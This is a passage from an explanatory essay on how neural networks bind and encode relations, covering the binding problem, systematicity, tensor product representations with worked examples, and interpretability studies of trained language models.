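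The argument doesn't apply to a network whose activations depend on more than which elements are present. For example, the "cats" neuron could output 2 when cats are the subject and 1 when they are the object. If the "dogs" neuron did the same, the two activations would be (2, 1) for "cats chase dogs" and (1, 2) for "dogs chase cats". The onion code in small recurrent networks works a bit like this, because it uses the size of activations to store position. However, the size could then no longer represent how confident the network is that cats are present, as a neuron's firing rate does in Barlow's account. Weak evidence for cats as the subject might produce the same activation as strong evidence for cats as the object.

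Von der Malsburg proposed that the brain uses timing instead. The "triangle" neuron would fire at the same moment as the "upper" neuron, and the "square" neuron would fire with the "lower" neuron a fraction of a second later. This needs no extra neurons, and any group can form immediately. But the groups have to fire one after another, so only a few fit into a normal reaction time. Von der Malsburg thinks the brain might use timing as a stopgap in unfamiliar situations and build faster, more specialised circuits for groups that turn out to be useful. A standard artificial neuron outputs one number for each input, so it has no timing to vary within a single response.

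### Why distributed codes don't automatically help

Spreading each element over many neurons doesn't solve the problem if the network only adds the elements' directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara. If the network adds a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, a duck perched on a capybara gets the same representation as a capybara perched on a duck. Using a larger layer or putting the directions at right angles wouldn't help, because changing the order of the terms doesn't change their sum.

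This gap in the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis matters for interpretability because methods such as sparse autoencoders produce a list of directions. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that these methods will not have fully succeeded until researchers know how, or whether, networks combine the directions into larger structures.

Dividing the elements into smaller features doesn't help either. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn discuss this in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), their critique of neural networks as models of the mind. A network might encode "cup" as a set of features that includes "has a handle". But "has a handle" isn't part of "cup" the way the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". The features describe cups, whereas the words occupy positions in the sentence, and swapping "John" and "Mary"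 changes its meaning.

### Neurons for combinations

The most direct solution is to add a neuron for each combination. A language with 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs has 10,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 sentences of the form "cats chase dogs", so this would take 100 billion neurons. If each noun could also have one of 1,000 adjectives, the number would rise by a factor of a million, to 10^17.

A network could have neurons for just a few important combinations, and von der Malsburg accepts that all neurons respond to combinations of something. But he argues that the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons, so most combinations can't have a neuron of their own.

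A code with a neuron for each word in each role needs far fewer neurons. It uses 10,000 for nouns as subjects, 10,000 for nouns as objects and 1,000 for verbs, or 21,000 in total. "Cats chase dogs" activates "cats as subject", "chase" and "dogs as object", while "dogs chase cats" activates a different set. The code can represent any sentence of this form without ambiguity, one sentence at a time.

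Using separate neurons for subjects, verbs and objects fails when a sentence has two clauses, as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out. "Cats chase dogs and birds fear foxes" activates two neurons of each kind, but nothing shows which subject or object belongs to which verb. The same neurons would be active for "birds chase dogs and cats fear foxes". There are two ways to match the subjects to the verbs and two ways to match the objects, which gives four readings. With three clauses, there are 36.

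Neurons for pairs of words would remove some of this confusion. A neuron for "cats chase" and another for "chase dogs" would connect cats to dogs through the verb. Covering every pair would take 20 million neurons, and the code would still fail when a verb occurs twice. "Cats chase dogs and foxes chase birds" would activate the same neurons as "cats chase birds and foxes chase dogs".

Fodor and Pylyshyn consider features that include the whole clause, such as being the one who loves Mary in "John loves Mary". They object that this takes about as many features as there are sentences. It also leaves out how clauses relate to each other, so "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" would have the same features as "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

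A better fix, at least for short lists of clauses, is to copy the role neurons for each clause. Two clauses would need 42,000 neurons and three would need 63,000. These numbers are manageable, but every additional position a word can occupy needs another copy, including positions in nested clauses.

Another option is to create neurons for combinations only when they are needed. *Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks* (Evans and Collins, 2013) describes networks in which each fact has its own node, which could be one neuron or a group. In their example, the fact that flower 217 is in garden 11 has a node linked to the flower, to the garden and to a general node for the relation "is inside". Further nodes can distinguish the container from the thing it contains. The general nodes store what the relation means, so the network doesn't have to store it with every fact.

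In such a network, the number of nodes grows with the number of facts it has learned rather than the number of possible facts. Evans and Collins accept that it would still need many more nodes than most semantic networks, and suggest that flexible learning may require them. Their approach seems more suitable for long-term memory than for reading a new sentence. A language model's weights are fixed after training, so it can't add a node and links for each sentence it reads. It has to encode new combinations in the activations of neurons it already has.

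### Systematicity

The role neurons have another problem, which is harder to see because it doesn't cause two sentences to be confused. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". This wouldn't have to be true if people learned English from a huge phrase book, since they could learn any entry without learning the others. Someone might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

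They call this connection between abilities systematicity. It applies to grammar rather than vocabulary, because someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". They argue that it also applies to thought, and probably to animals. They think it would be strange if an animal could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. They offer no experiment to show this, but say they are prepared to bet on it.

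Their explanation is that the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts, and that each part makes about the same contribution to both. The second condition, compositionality, is needed because sharing words isn't always enough. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help much in understanding "kicked the bucket".

An older argument for the same conclusion was that people can understand indefinitely many sentences, which requires some way of building sentences from parts. Defenders of neural networks could reply that nobody understands more than a finite number. The argument from systematicity avoids this reply because it relies only on ordinary short sentences.

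The code with 21,000 neurons doesn't explain systematicity. The neurons for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have similar labels but needn't have anything else in common. Suppose a network learns that cats have whiskers from sentences in which cats chase things. It does this by raising the weight between "cats as subject" and a score for "whiskers" from 0 to 1. The weight from "cats as object" is still 0, so the network can't apply what it has learned to "dogs chase cats". With enough examples of both kinds, it would learn both weights and apply the fact in both cases. But it would have both abilities only because its training examples happened to include both kinds.

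*Systematicity redux* summarises the challenge as a dilemma for anyone who wants neural networks to replace symbolic theories. A network that doesn't explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of thought, and one that explains it by implementing structured symbols isn't an alternative to the symbolic theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that the argument wrongly assumes that neural networks lack structured representations, which researchers had already tried many times to build.

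The dilemma is a much smaller problem for the claim that activations can encode relations. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that a network could implement a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on written symbols, and so could use structured symbols. Such a network might not provide a new theory of the mind, but some of its states would still encode who chases whom.

### A tensor product representation in numbers

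In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a way for a network to encode structure without a separate neuron for every word in every role. In his tensor product representations, each word has a vector, called a filler, and each position in the sentence has another vector, called a role. The network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a grid of numbers. It then adds up the grids for all the words in the sentence.

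Suppose the fillers are (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and the roles are (1, 1) for subject and (1, −1) for object. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out.) Cats as subject gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the grid for dogs as object gives "cats chase dogs":

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

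For "dogs chase cats", the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The order in which the network adds the grids still makes no difference. The two sentences get different results because the network combines each animal with its role before adding the grids.

Recovering a filler from the grid is called unbinding. Here, it means multiplying the grid by a role vector and dividing by that vector's squared length, which is 2 for both roles. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs":

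$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The answer is the vector for cats. The same calculation on the grid for "dogs chase cats" gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs. Using the object vector on the first grid also gives (0, 1), since dogs are the object there.

Now suppose that four neurons, whose activations can be negative, hold the four numbers in the grid.

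| Sentence | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cats chase cats | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs chase dogs | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The top-left neuron only shows how many times cats are mentioned. The top-right neuron gives more information about the relation, because it outputs 1 when cats are only the subject and −1 when they are only the object. A researcher who tried only the first two sentences could reasonably label it "cats chase dogs". But its activation is 0 both when cats chase cats and when dogs chase dogs, so it can't distinguish a sentence with cats in both roles from one with no cats.

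The label becomes less accurate if the code includes another animal. With the vector (1, 1) for foxes, "foxes chase dogs" gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top-right neuron outputs 1, as it does for "cats chase dogs". Unbinding can identify the foxes because it uses the whole grid. A single neuron in this code can therefore carry some information about the relation without determining which relation it is.

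### When unbinding is exact

As McCoy and colleagues explain, unbinding is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The calculation is simplest when the vectors are at right angles, but they don't have to be.

Suppose the object's role vector were (1, 0) instead of (1, −1), while the subject's was still (1, 1). "Cats chase dogs" would then give

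$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by the subject vector and dividing by 2 gives (1, 0.5), which is cats plus half of dogs. To recover cats exactly, the network has to multiply by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. That vector is (0, 1), and multiplying by it gives (1, 0), which is cats.

No calculation can fix the problem if the roles aren't independent. Suppose we return to the original vectors and add a third role, recipient, with the vector (2, 0), which is the sum of the vectors for subject and object. Dogs as recipient would then give the same grid as "dogs chase dogs". A network with only two numbers for each role can't keep three roles independent, because at most two vectors of that length can be independent. McCoy and colleagues add that unbinding can still be very accurate in practice when the roles aren't independent.

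The grids can also get large. Binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers each produces a grid of a million numbers. If a whole clause fills a role in a larger sentence, as in "foxes know that cats chase dogs", the network has to multiply the clause's grid by another role vector, so each level of nesting makes the result larger. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the later work on such codes as a set of tricks for avoiding such large grids. The most common trick is to compress the grid back to the length of the original vectors, which makes the recovery approximate.

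They also describe a related method that keeps the length fixed from the start. If $x$ is the vector for the subject and $y$ is the vector for the object, the representation is

$$r = Ax + By$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two different grids of weights. For long vectors and random rotations $A$ and $B$, the rotated copy of "cats" for the subject is nearly at right angles to the copy for the object. A later neuron can then test for cats in either role by taking the dot product with the appropriate copy. The more positions the network has to encode in the same vector, the more the copies interfere with one another.

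### Whether the parts have to be there

These codes may not have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. The word "cats" is literally part of the sentence "cats chase dogs". Tim van Gelder called this concatenative compositionality in a 1990 paper. He distinguished it from functional compositionality, which requires only a general and reliable way to build the whole from its parts and to get the parts back.

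As a simple example, we can encode two numbers as one by using them as the exponents of 2 and 3. The pair (3, 5) becomes 2³ × 3⁵, or 1,944. Neither 3 nor 5 appears among its digits, but we can recover both numbers and their order by counting how many times 1,944 divides evenly by 2 (three times) and by 3 (five times).

Tensor products can work in the same way. Suppose we keep the original roles but change the fillers to (1, 1) for cats and (1, −1) for dogs. Cats as subject and the whole of "cats chase dogs" are then

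$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

No piece of the second grid is a copy of the first. Unbinding the subject still gives (1, 1), the vector for cats.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 that this isn't enough. They argued that when the network runs, only the activations for the whole sentence exist. The grid for "cats as subject" is part of a mathematical description of those activations, so it can't cause anything. In a symbolic program, by contrast, the token for "cats" is present in the machine and can affect what happens next.

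They may be right that the grid for the part isn't itself a cause, but the network can respond to cats being the subject. In the example with the original vectors, a later neuron could add half of the top-left activation to half of the top-right one. It would output 1 for "cats chase dogs" and "cats chase cats", and 0 for "dogs chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs". For sentences about these two animals, it detects cats as the subject in a single step. The earlier activations therefore encode the relation in a form the network can use, even if none of them is a separate token for cats.

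Fodor and McLaughlin's other, stronger objection is that a theory has to explain why minds are systematic, not just show that a network could be. Smolensky's method uses the same vector for cats in both roles, but neural networks in general don't have to. A network could use one vector for cats as subject and an unrelated one for cats as object, and it would have the same problem as the 21,000 neurons.

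But symbolic systems have a similar problem. A program with separate lists of nouns for subjects and objects could handle "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage in which subject and object noun phrases have different structures. This is evidence that human language is systematic, but it doesn't show that every system of structured symbols has to be. Both kinds of theory need a further reason for using the same parts in every position. For networks, training might provide one, since a network that reuses a vector doesn't have to learn everything about cats twice.

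*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that researchers had proposed quite a few networks as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but that it was generally unclear whether these networks met the challenge. The tensor product example does at least show that activations can encode relations without a neuron for each combination.

### What a list of labels leaves out

The binding problem therefore rules out a code in which each neuron shows only whether one element is present and the list of active neurons is the whole meaning. It doesn't rule out a neural code for relations, or even single neurons that respond to a particular relation, such as the later neuron that detects cats as subject. But such a neuron depends on earlier activations that already encode the roles, and there are far too many possible relations for each to have its own neuron.

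A researcher could easily mistake a systematic code for a dictionary. Suppose a network encodes subjects and objects with the formula $Ax + By$. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that a method such as a sparse autoencoder would probably find two directions for each noun, one for each role. They call these duplicates "echo features". For 10,000 nouns, the researcher would get a list of 20,000 directions, just like the list of role neurons. The list wouldn't show that the same two grids of weights, $A$ and $B$, connect every pair of directions, which is what makes the code systematic.

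If the network instead multiplied the vectors for two nouns directly, there could be a separate direction for every ordered pair, or 100 million in total. Many pairs would be too rare for the autoencoder to find. Wattenberg and Viégas stress that these arguments are conjectural and rely on idealised networks. They suggest looking for a single transformation that matches up many duplicate directions. Finding one would be strong evidence for echo features.

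Echo features could also explain why a direction that predicts a network's behaviour isn't always the best one for changing it. Steering against "cats as subject" would leave "cats as object" in place, and later layers might rely more on the latter. To predict the effect, a researcher would have to know how the network uses each role, and labelling each direction separately doesn't show this.

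## How trained networks encode relations

The tensor product code for "cats chase dogs" used hand-picked vectors, so it shows that activations can encode relations, but not that training produces such codes. Researchers have looked for relations inside trained networks, from small ones with 16 neurons in a layer to language models with about 70 billion weights, and have usually found them spread over many neurons.

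### Whether two pairs match

Psychologists test abstract thought in animals and children with a task using two pairs of objects. The pairs match if the objects within each pair are identical, or if the objects within each pair are different. Two circles match two stars, and a circle with a square matches a star with a moon, but two circles don't match a star with a moon. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while pigeons have not. Some researchers argued that the task required a symbolic architecture and that neural networks wouldn't generalise correctly.

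Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the task in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the network answered perfectly even for objects that weren't in its training data. The obvious way to solve the task is to check each pair for sameness and then compare the results, as the four-input circuit does with states P and Q. The researchers wanted to know whether anything inside the network had the same function as P and Q.

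They tested this by swapping activations. Suppose the network receives the objects (A, B, C, D). The objects within each pair differ, so the answer is yes. They then copy in the activations that are supposed to encode "the first pair is the same" from a run on (E, E, F, G). If those activations do encode that, the network should now answer no. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, and guessing would score about 0.5.

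Groups of whole neurons did badly. The best group a search found in the first layer scored 0.60. The researchers then had a program learn a rotation of the layer's axes and swapped readings along the rotated axes instead. In a layer with 16 neurons, two rotated axes for each relation scored 0.97, and eight scored 1.00. Replacing the learned axes with the closest whole neurons gave only 0.73.

A smaller network from the same paper shows why rotation can make such a difference. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output yes only if both are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and it outputs yes if the two activations add up to more than 1.8.

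| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | No |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | No |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | Yes |

The first input affects both neurons, so copying neuron 1's activation transfers only part of that input's effect. If neuron 1 alone encoded the first input, copying its activation from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) would change the answer to yes. Instead, the activations become 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the answer is still no. Turning the axes back by 20 degrees puts each input on its own axis. Copying the value along the first input's axis gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer changes to yes.

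For the matching task, this is strong evidence that the rotated axes encode the two sameness relations, but weaker evidence that no set of neurons does. The search covered only blocks of neighbouring neurons, and there are about 43 million ways to assign each of 16 neurons to one relation, the other or neither. The paper gives the same nine search scores for this experiment and for another on a different network, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The scores for the rotated axes come from the same data that the program used to learn the rotation, which could inflate them. However, the method couldn't raise the score at all on small untrained networks, only on untrained networks whose layer was far larger than the input.

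A high score on the swap test also doesn't show what the axes encode, because a state would pass if it stored both objects and later layers compared them. The researchers therefore tried to identify the first object from the axes for "same", and scored about 0.5, which is chance. These axes apparently encode sameness without encoding which objects are the same.

The result was different for a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". A group of rotated axes seemed to encode whether one word implies the other, with a score of 1.00. But the researchers could split this group almost perfectly into a part for each word, so it stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them.

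In their later paper, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the vehicles of content in trained networks generally aren't neurons or sets of neurons. They cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that a vehicle might be a set of points in activation space, such as all the points on one side of a boundary.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Sameness has only two values, so one axis could encode it, but lists and sentences need a code for which element fills which position. In August 2026 McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether trained networks use something like his tensor products. Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps.

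1. Run many inputs through a trained network and record the vectors that encode them.
2. Choose a set of fillers and roles, such as letters and their positions in a list.
3. Fit an equation that builds a vector for each input from its fillers and roles, so that the results are as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
4. Put the equation's vectors into the network in place of its own, and check whether the output is still correct.

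The equation is

$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for a filler and its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies them into a grid. $W$ and $b$ then stretch, rotate and shift the sum of the grids, which gives a vector of the right length. Fitting sets all of these numbers.

The researchers started with networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. A network that turns QMZ into ZMQ has to encode which letters occur and where. The researchers tried five sets of roles.

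| Roles | Role of M in the list QMZC |
|---|---|
| From the left | Second |
| From the right | Third from the end |
| From both ends | One letter before it, two after |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z |
| No positions | Present |

They did this for three tasks and four network designs. With positions counted from both ends, the equation's vectors gave an average accuracy above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations and 0.973 in the other. Roles without positions did badly throughout, as expected, because all three tasks depend on order. Those roles worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the order of the input doesn't matter.

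The equation wouldn't fit a network that gave each list an arbitrary vector. If roles count from the left, for instance, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS has to equal the vector for VMZ, because Q and S cancel. Having more numbers to adjust doesn't explain the success either, because the 729 possible neighbour roles did worse than the 21 roles that count from both ends.

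The results don't show exactly which roles a network uses. Roles based on position from both ends include the position from the left, so they would fit a network that counted only from the left just as well.

### Language models and edits to their vectors

McCoy and colleagues studied seven language models, using the vector at the full stop because it is the earliest place where a model has information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to rebuild the sentence from that vector. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder succeeded every time with both the real vectors and those computed from the equation. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word position worked better than roles based on grammar.

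A separate decoder can't show that the language model itself uses the structure, so the researchers tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the input, except those for the prompts' fixed wording. The model's accuracy hardly changed, and the largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

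The best roles for GPT-OSS were specific to each task. One role in the programming task was "second letter in the list that is the value of x". The equation also worked best when each vector included earlier words as well as the current one. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" then contains all five words, each with a role that combines the word's own position with the position of "poet".

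The equation also lets researchers edit the model's own vectors. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the equation's vector for "polite" describing the object and added its vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then usually behaved as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In another edit, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 0.903.

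Each edit changes every number in a vector. This fits a distributed code, but a few of the numbers could still account for most of the edit's effect, since it changes those too.

Editing the vectors at a word was usually enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word to a different position worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors at other words. GPT-OSS therefore seems to encode a word's identity mostly at that word, and the structure of the sentence across the text. The identity of "polite" may still be a pattern over many neurons, even if it is encoded at one place in the text.

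### Pairs that the equation has never seen

None of this shows that the codes are systematic. A network could have an unrelated vector for each word in each role, like the 21,000 role neurons, and DISCOVER could learn each one. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some filler-role pairs when they fitted the equation.

With the vectors from the tensor product example, suppose the fitting data never include dogs as the subject. The equation can still learn the vector (0, 1) for dogs from sentences where they are the object, and the vector (1, 1) for subjects from sentences about cats. For dogs as the subject, it then predicts

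$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This will be correct if the network combines every word with its role in the same way. If the network has a separate, unrelated vector for dogs as the subject, no one could work out that vector from the fitting data.

In that case, the best strategy would be to place the familiar elements and guess how the others fit into the remaining positions. With n unfamiliar pairs, there are n! ways to do this, so the chance of guessing correctly is 1/n!, or one in six for three pairs.

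DISCOVER generally did much better than the baseline, especially when there were several unfamiliar pairs. It beat the baseline for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, for all the letter networks except transformers trained to interleave, and for all six GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic. GPT-OSS may encode numbers differently in different positions, or the equation may have fitted arithmetic too loosely to predict new pairs.

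The successes are good evidence that training often leads networks to reuse a word's code in different positions. They also count against reading the vectors as a list of separate labels, such as "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object", because no one could predict the missing items from such a list.

Researchers still have to supply the roles for DISCOVER, which is much easier for arithmetic than for a newspaper article. DISCOVER also describes the finished vectors without showing how the network computes them, so its success doesn't mean that any layer multiplies fillers by roles. The formula $Ax + By$ for subjects and objects is a special case of DISCOVER's equation, so researchers can't use the method to determine whether a network uses that formula or another from the same family.

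Systematic vectors don't guarantee systematic behaviour, either. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into descriptions of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object. The test with withheld pairs doesn't contradict this, because the researchers withheld the pairs only from DISCOVER, after the networks had already learned from them.

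McCoy and colleagues use an example from word vectors to explain how both results could be true. A sum leads from the vector for "king" to the one for "queen", but it would fail if the training text had never included "queen", because that word's vector would be arbitrary. Similarly, a network might develop a systematic code only for the combinations that appear in its training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly object that this leaves systematicity partly unexplained.

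### Eliminating, implementing or approximating symbols

These results bear on an old dispute about whether theories of thought need symbols. According to eliminativism, they don't, because networks actually produce thought and symbolic descriptions of it are often misleading. According to implementationalism, which McCoy and colleagues attribute to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues prefer limitivism, which comes from Smolensky's 1988 paper. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the limit involves more training, larger networks, less noise or something else.

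McCoy and colleagues' most interesting evidence comes from the full-stop vectors of complicated sentences. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder rebuilt 71% of sentences exactly from the model's real vectors, but 96% from the equation's versions of them. This is surprising because the decoder was trained only on real vectors. They infer that the real vectors have a symbolic structure with some noise, and that the decoder came to depend on this structure. The equation produces the same structure without the noise, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes.

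The decoder plausibly depends on the structure, but the noise needn't be a flaw in the symbols. A language model also uses the vector at a full stop to predict the next word, so the vector probably carries information about topic and tone. This information could interfere with the decoder, and the equation omits it because it has no role for such information. An implementationalist could therefore say that the symbols are exact and merely share the vector with other information. The failed edits are just as ambiguous, since a poor choice of roles could have caused them.

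The results are harder to reconcile with a strong form of eliminativism, because a description in terms of fillers and roles correctly predicted the effects of most of the edits. But McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could do every task they studied. Ordinary language also depends on statistical regularities that no such program captures well, and an eliminativist would expect symbolic descriptions to work less well there.

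### Tags that bind words together

A language model also has to keep track of which things in a passage go together. After reading "The cat is in the kitchen and the dog is in the garden", it should be able to say where the dog is. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt propose that models do this with binding identifiers, vectors that work like matching tags. The model adds one pair of tags to its activations at "cat" and "kitchen", and a different pair at "dog" and "garden". To locate the dog, it picks the place whose tag matches the dog's.

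Adding a tag to an animal works in a transformer because the model has a separate list of activations at each word, so the dog's tag is in the same list as the dog. If the model added both animals and both tags together in a single list, the total would be the same whichever animal had which tag. For the same reason, simple addition cannot distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck.

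Feng and Steinhardt found that randomly chosen vectors didn't work as tags, but vectors between two working tags, or further along the same line, often did. The model had trouble telling apart tags that were close together. Binding identifiers therefore support a distributed, graded code, unlike the tokens in a payroll program, where nothing lies between "E17" and "E18".

Later work suggests that such tags are only part of the explanation. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine language models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on ten binding tasks. The models used a pair's position in the passage to retrieve its members, but this became unreliable for pairs in the middle. They also used a lexical mechanism, which finds a word through its partner (the cat through "kitchen"), and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the word. An experiment that changes only one of these three mechanisms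 could therefore easily underestimate how well the model has bound a pair.

### Attention heads that follow a rule

An attention block in a transformer has several heads, each with its own weights. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that help Llama 3 70B follow an abstract rule. For example, a prompt might be "lamp river lamp, stone cup stone, tree shoe". The last word of each group repeats the first, so the answer is "tree". In other prompts, the last word repeats the second. The model was right 95% of the time, although the words were random and gave no clue to the rule.

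Yang and colleagues argue that the model works out the answer in three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each complete group with the words before it, and encode which position it repeats. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use this to predict that the missing word will also repeat the word in the first position. Finally, "retrieval heads" fetch that word, "tree".

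To separate the rule from the words, the researchers swapped activations between prompts like the one above and prompts like "river lamp lamp, cup stone stone, shoe tree". Each complete group ends in the same word as before, and the answer is still "tree", but the last word now repeats the second. If a head's output encodes only the word, copying it into the original prompt should make no difference. If it encodes the position, the model should move from "tree" towards "shoe". A fairly small number of heads caused this shift. Removing the most important heads of any of the three types quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, while in a control test the researchers had to remove almost every head to do the same. The swaps and removals each used only 20 prompts.

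These results support localised processing of a distributed code. A few heads do most of the processing, but this isn't evidence for a local code, because each head outputs a whole vector rather than a single neuron's activation. Yang and colleagues identified what the heads encode by comparing these vectors with one another, not by finding an activation for "first position". The vectors also kept some information about the particular words, so they describe the model as carrying out only an approximate version of the three stages.

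*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task and found that these mechanisms can emerge from training without special features in the network's design. Networks trained on few words and few rules first relied on simple statistics, and developed symbolic mechanisms only after much more training.

### Neurons for particular relations

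The best evidence for something like a local code comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied how two Llama 2 models answer questions about 12 relations, such as who runs a company or which constellation a star belongs to. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguished questions about that relation from questions about others, and kept the top 3,000. This is about 0.4% of the 835,584 neurons they considered in the smaller model. (Their count includes the entries of each block's output, which aren't neurons in the usual sense.)

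They then set these neurons to zero and asked the model about new companies, stars and so on. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons are specific to relations and don't depend on the things related. The new questions used the same wording as the old ones, so the neurons might instead respond to words such as "CEO". But removing them usually reduced accuracy on the same questions in other languages too, which makes that explanation less likely.

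Even so, the network uses many neurons to encode each relation. Removing 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, but the model still correctly answered about 20% of questions about people's occupations after losing 50,000. The neurons also seem to compensate for one another. Across the 12 relations, the smaller model got 103 questions right without the top 1,000 neurons but wrong without the top 3,000. When the researchers removed only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000, the model failed on just 25 of those questions.

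Many neurons also serve more than one relation. The sets for a person's occupation and for an athlete's playing position share 297 neurons, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 11. Removing the neurons for one relation sometimes made the model worse at another and sometimes made it better. On the whole, these results support a distributed code in which some neurons are much more important to a relation than others.

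The questions also don't test whether the neurons encode who or what fills each position in the relation. For example, a question might name a company and ask who runs it, so a neuron can help just by indicating that the question is about running a company. Similarly, the "chasing" neuron in the binding problem indicates chasing without encoding who chases whom.

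## Whether weights are signs

Weights can't be signs in the way that activations can, though people often say that weights "store" facts or "represent" knowledge. People say this because when a language model answers a question about who runs a company, its activations exist only while it processes the question, so whatever it learned about the company beforehand has to be in its weights.

The setter neuron's weight of −1 on spaniels' snouts is the same for every photograph, so it can't signal what any particular photograph shows. But it determines how the network would respond if a snout appeared. So if the weight has content, that content is general, something like "a spaniel's snout counts against the dog being an Irish setter".

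A weight varies with the training data, so it might be an index of a regularity in the training photographs, much as the width of a tree ring is an index of that year's weather. But the rest of the network doesn't use the weight as evidence about those photographs. For Peirce, a habit in the interpreter ties a symbol to its object. If later layers interpret activations, the weights in those layers are closer to that habit than to signs.

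### Explicit and tacit representation

A system represents something explicitly if it has a separate state with that content and other parts of the system read the state. It represents something tacitly if its machinery disposes it to act accordingly without any such state. A payroll program might look up the overtime rate, 1.5, in a table. An old mechanical calculator could instead have gears that turn one and a half times as far for overtime hours, with no stored rate to look up. In the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program whose designer had a rival who said the program thought it should get its queen out early. The program did play that way, but no line of its code contained that advice.

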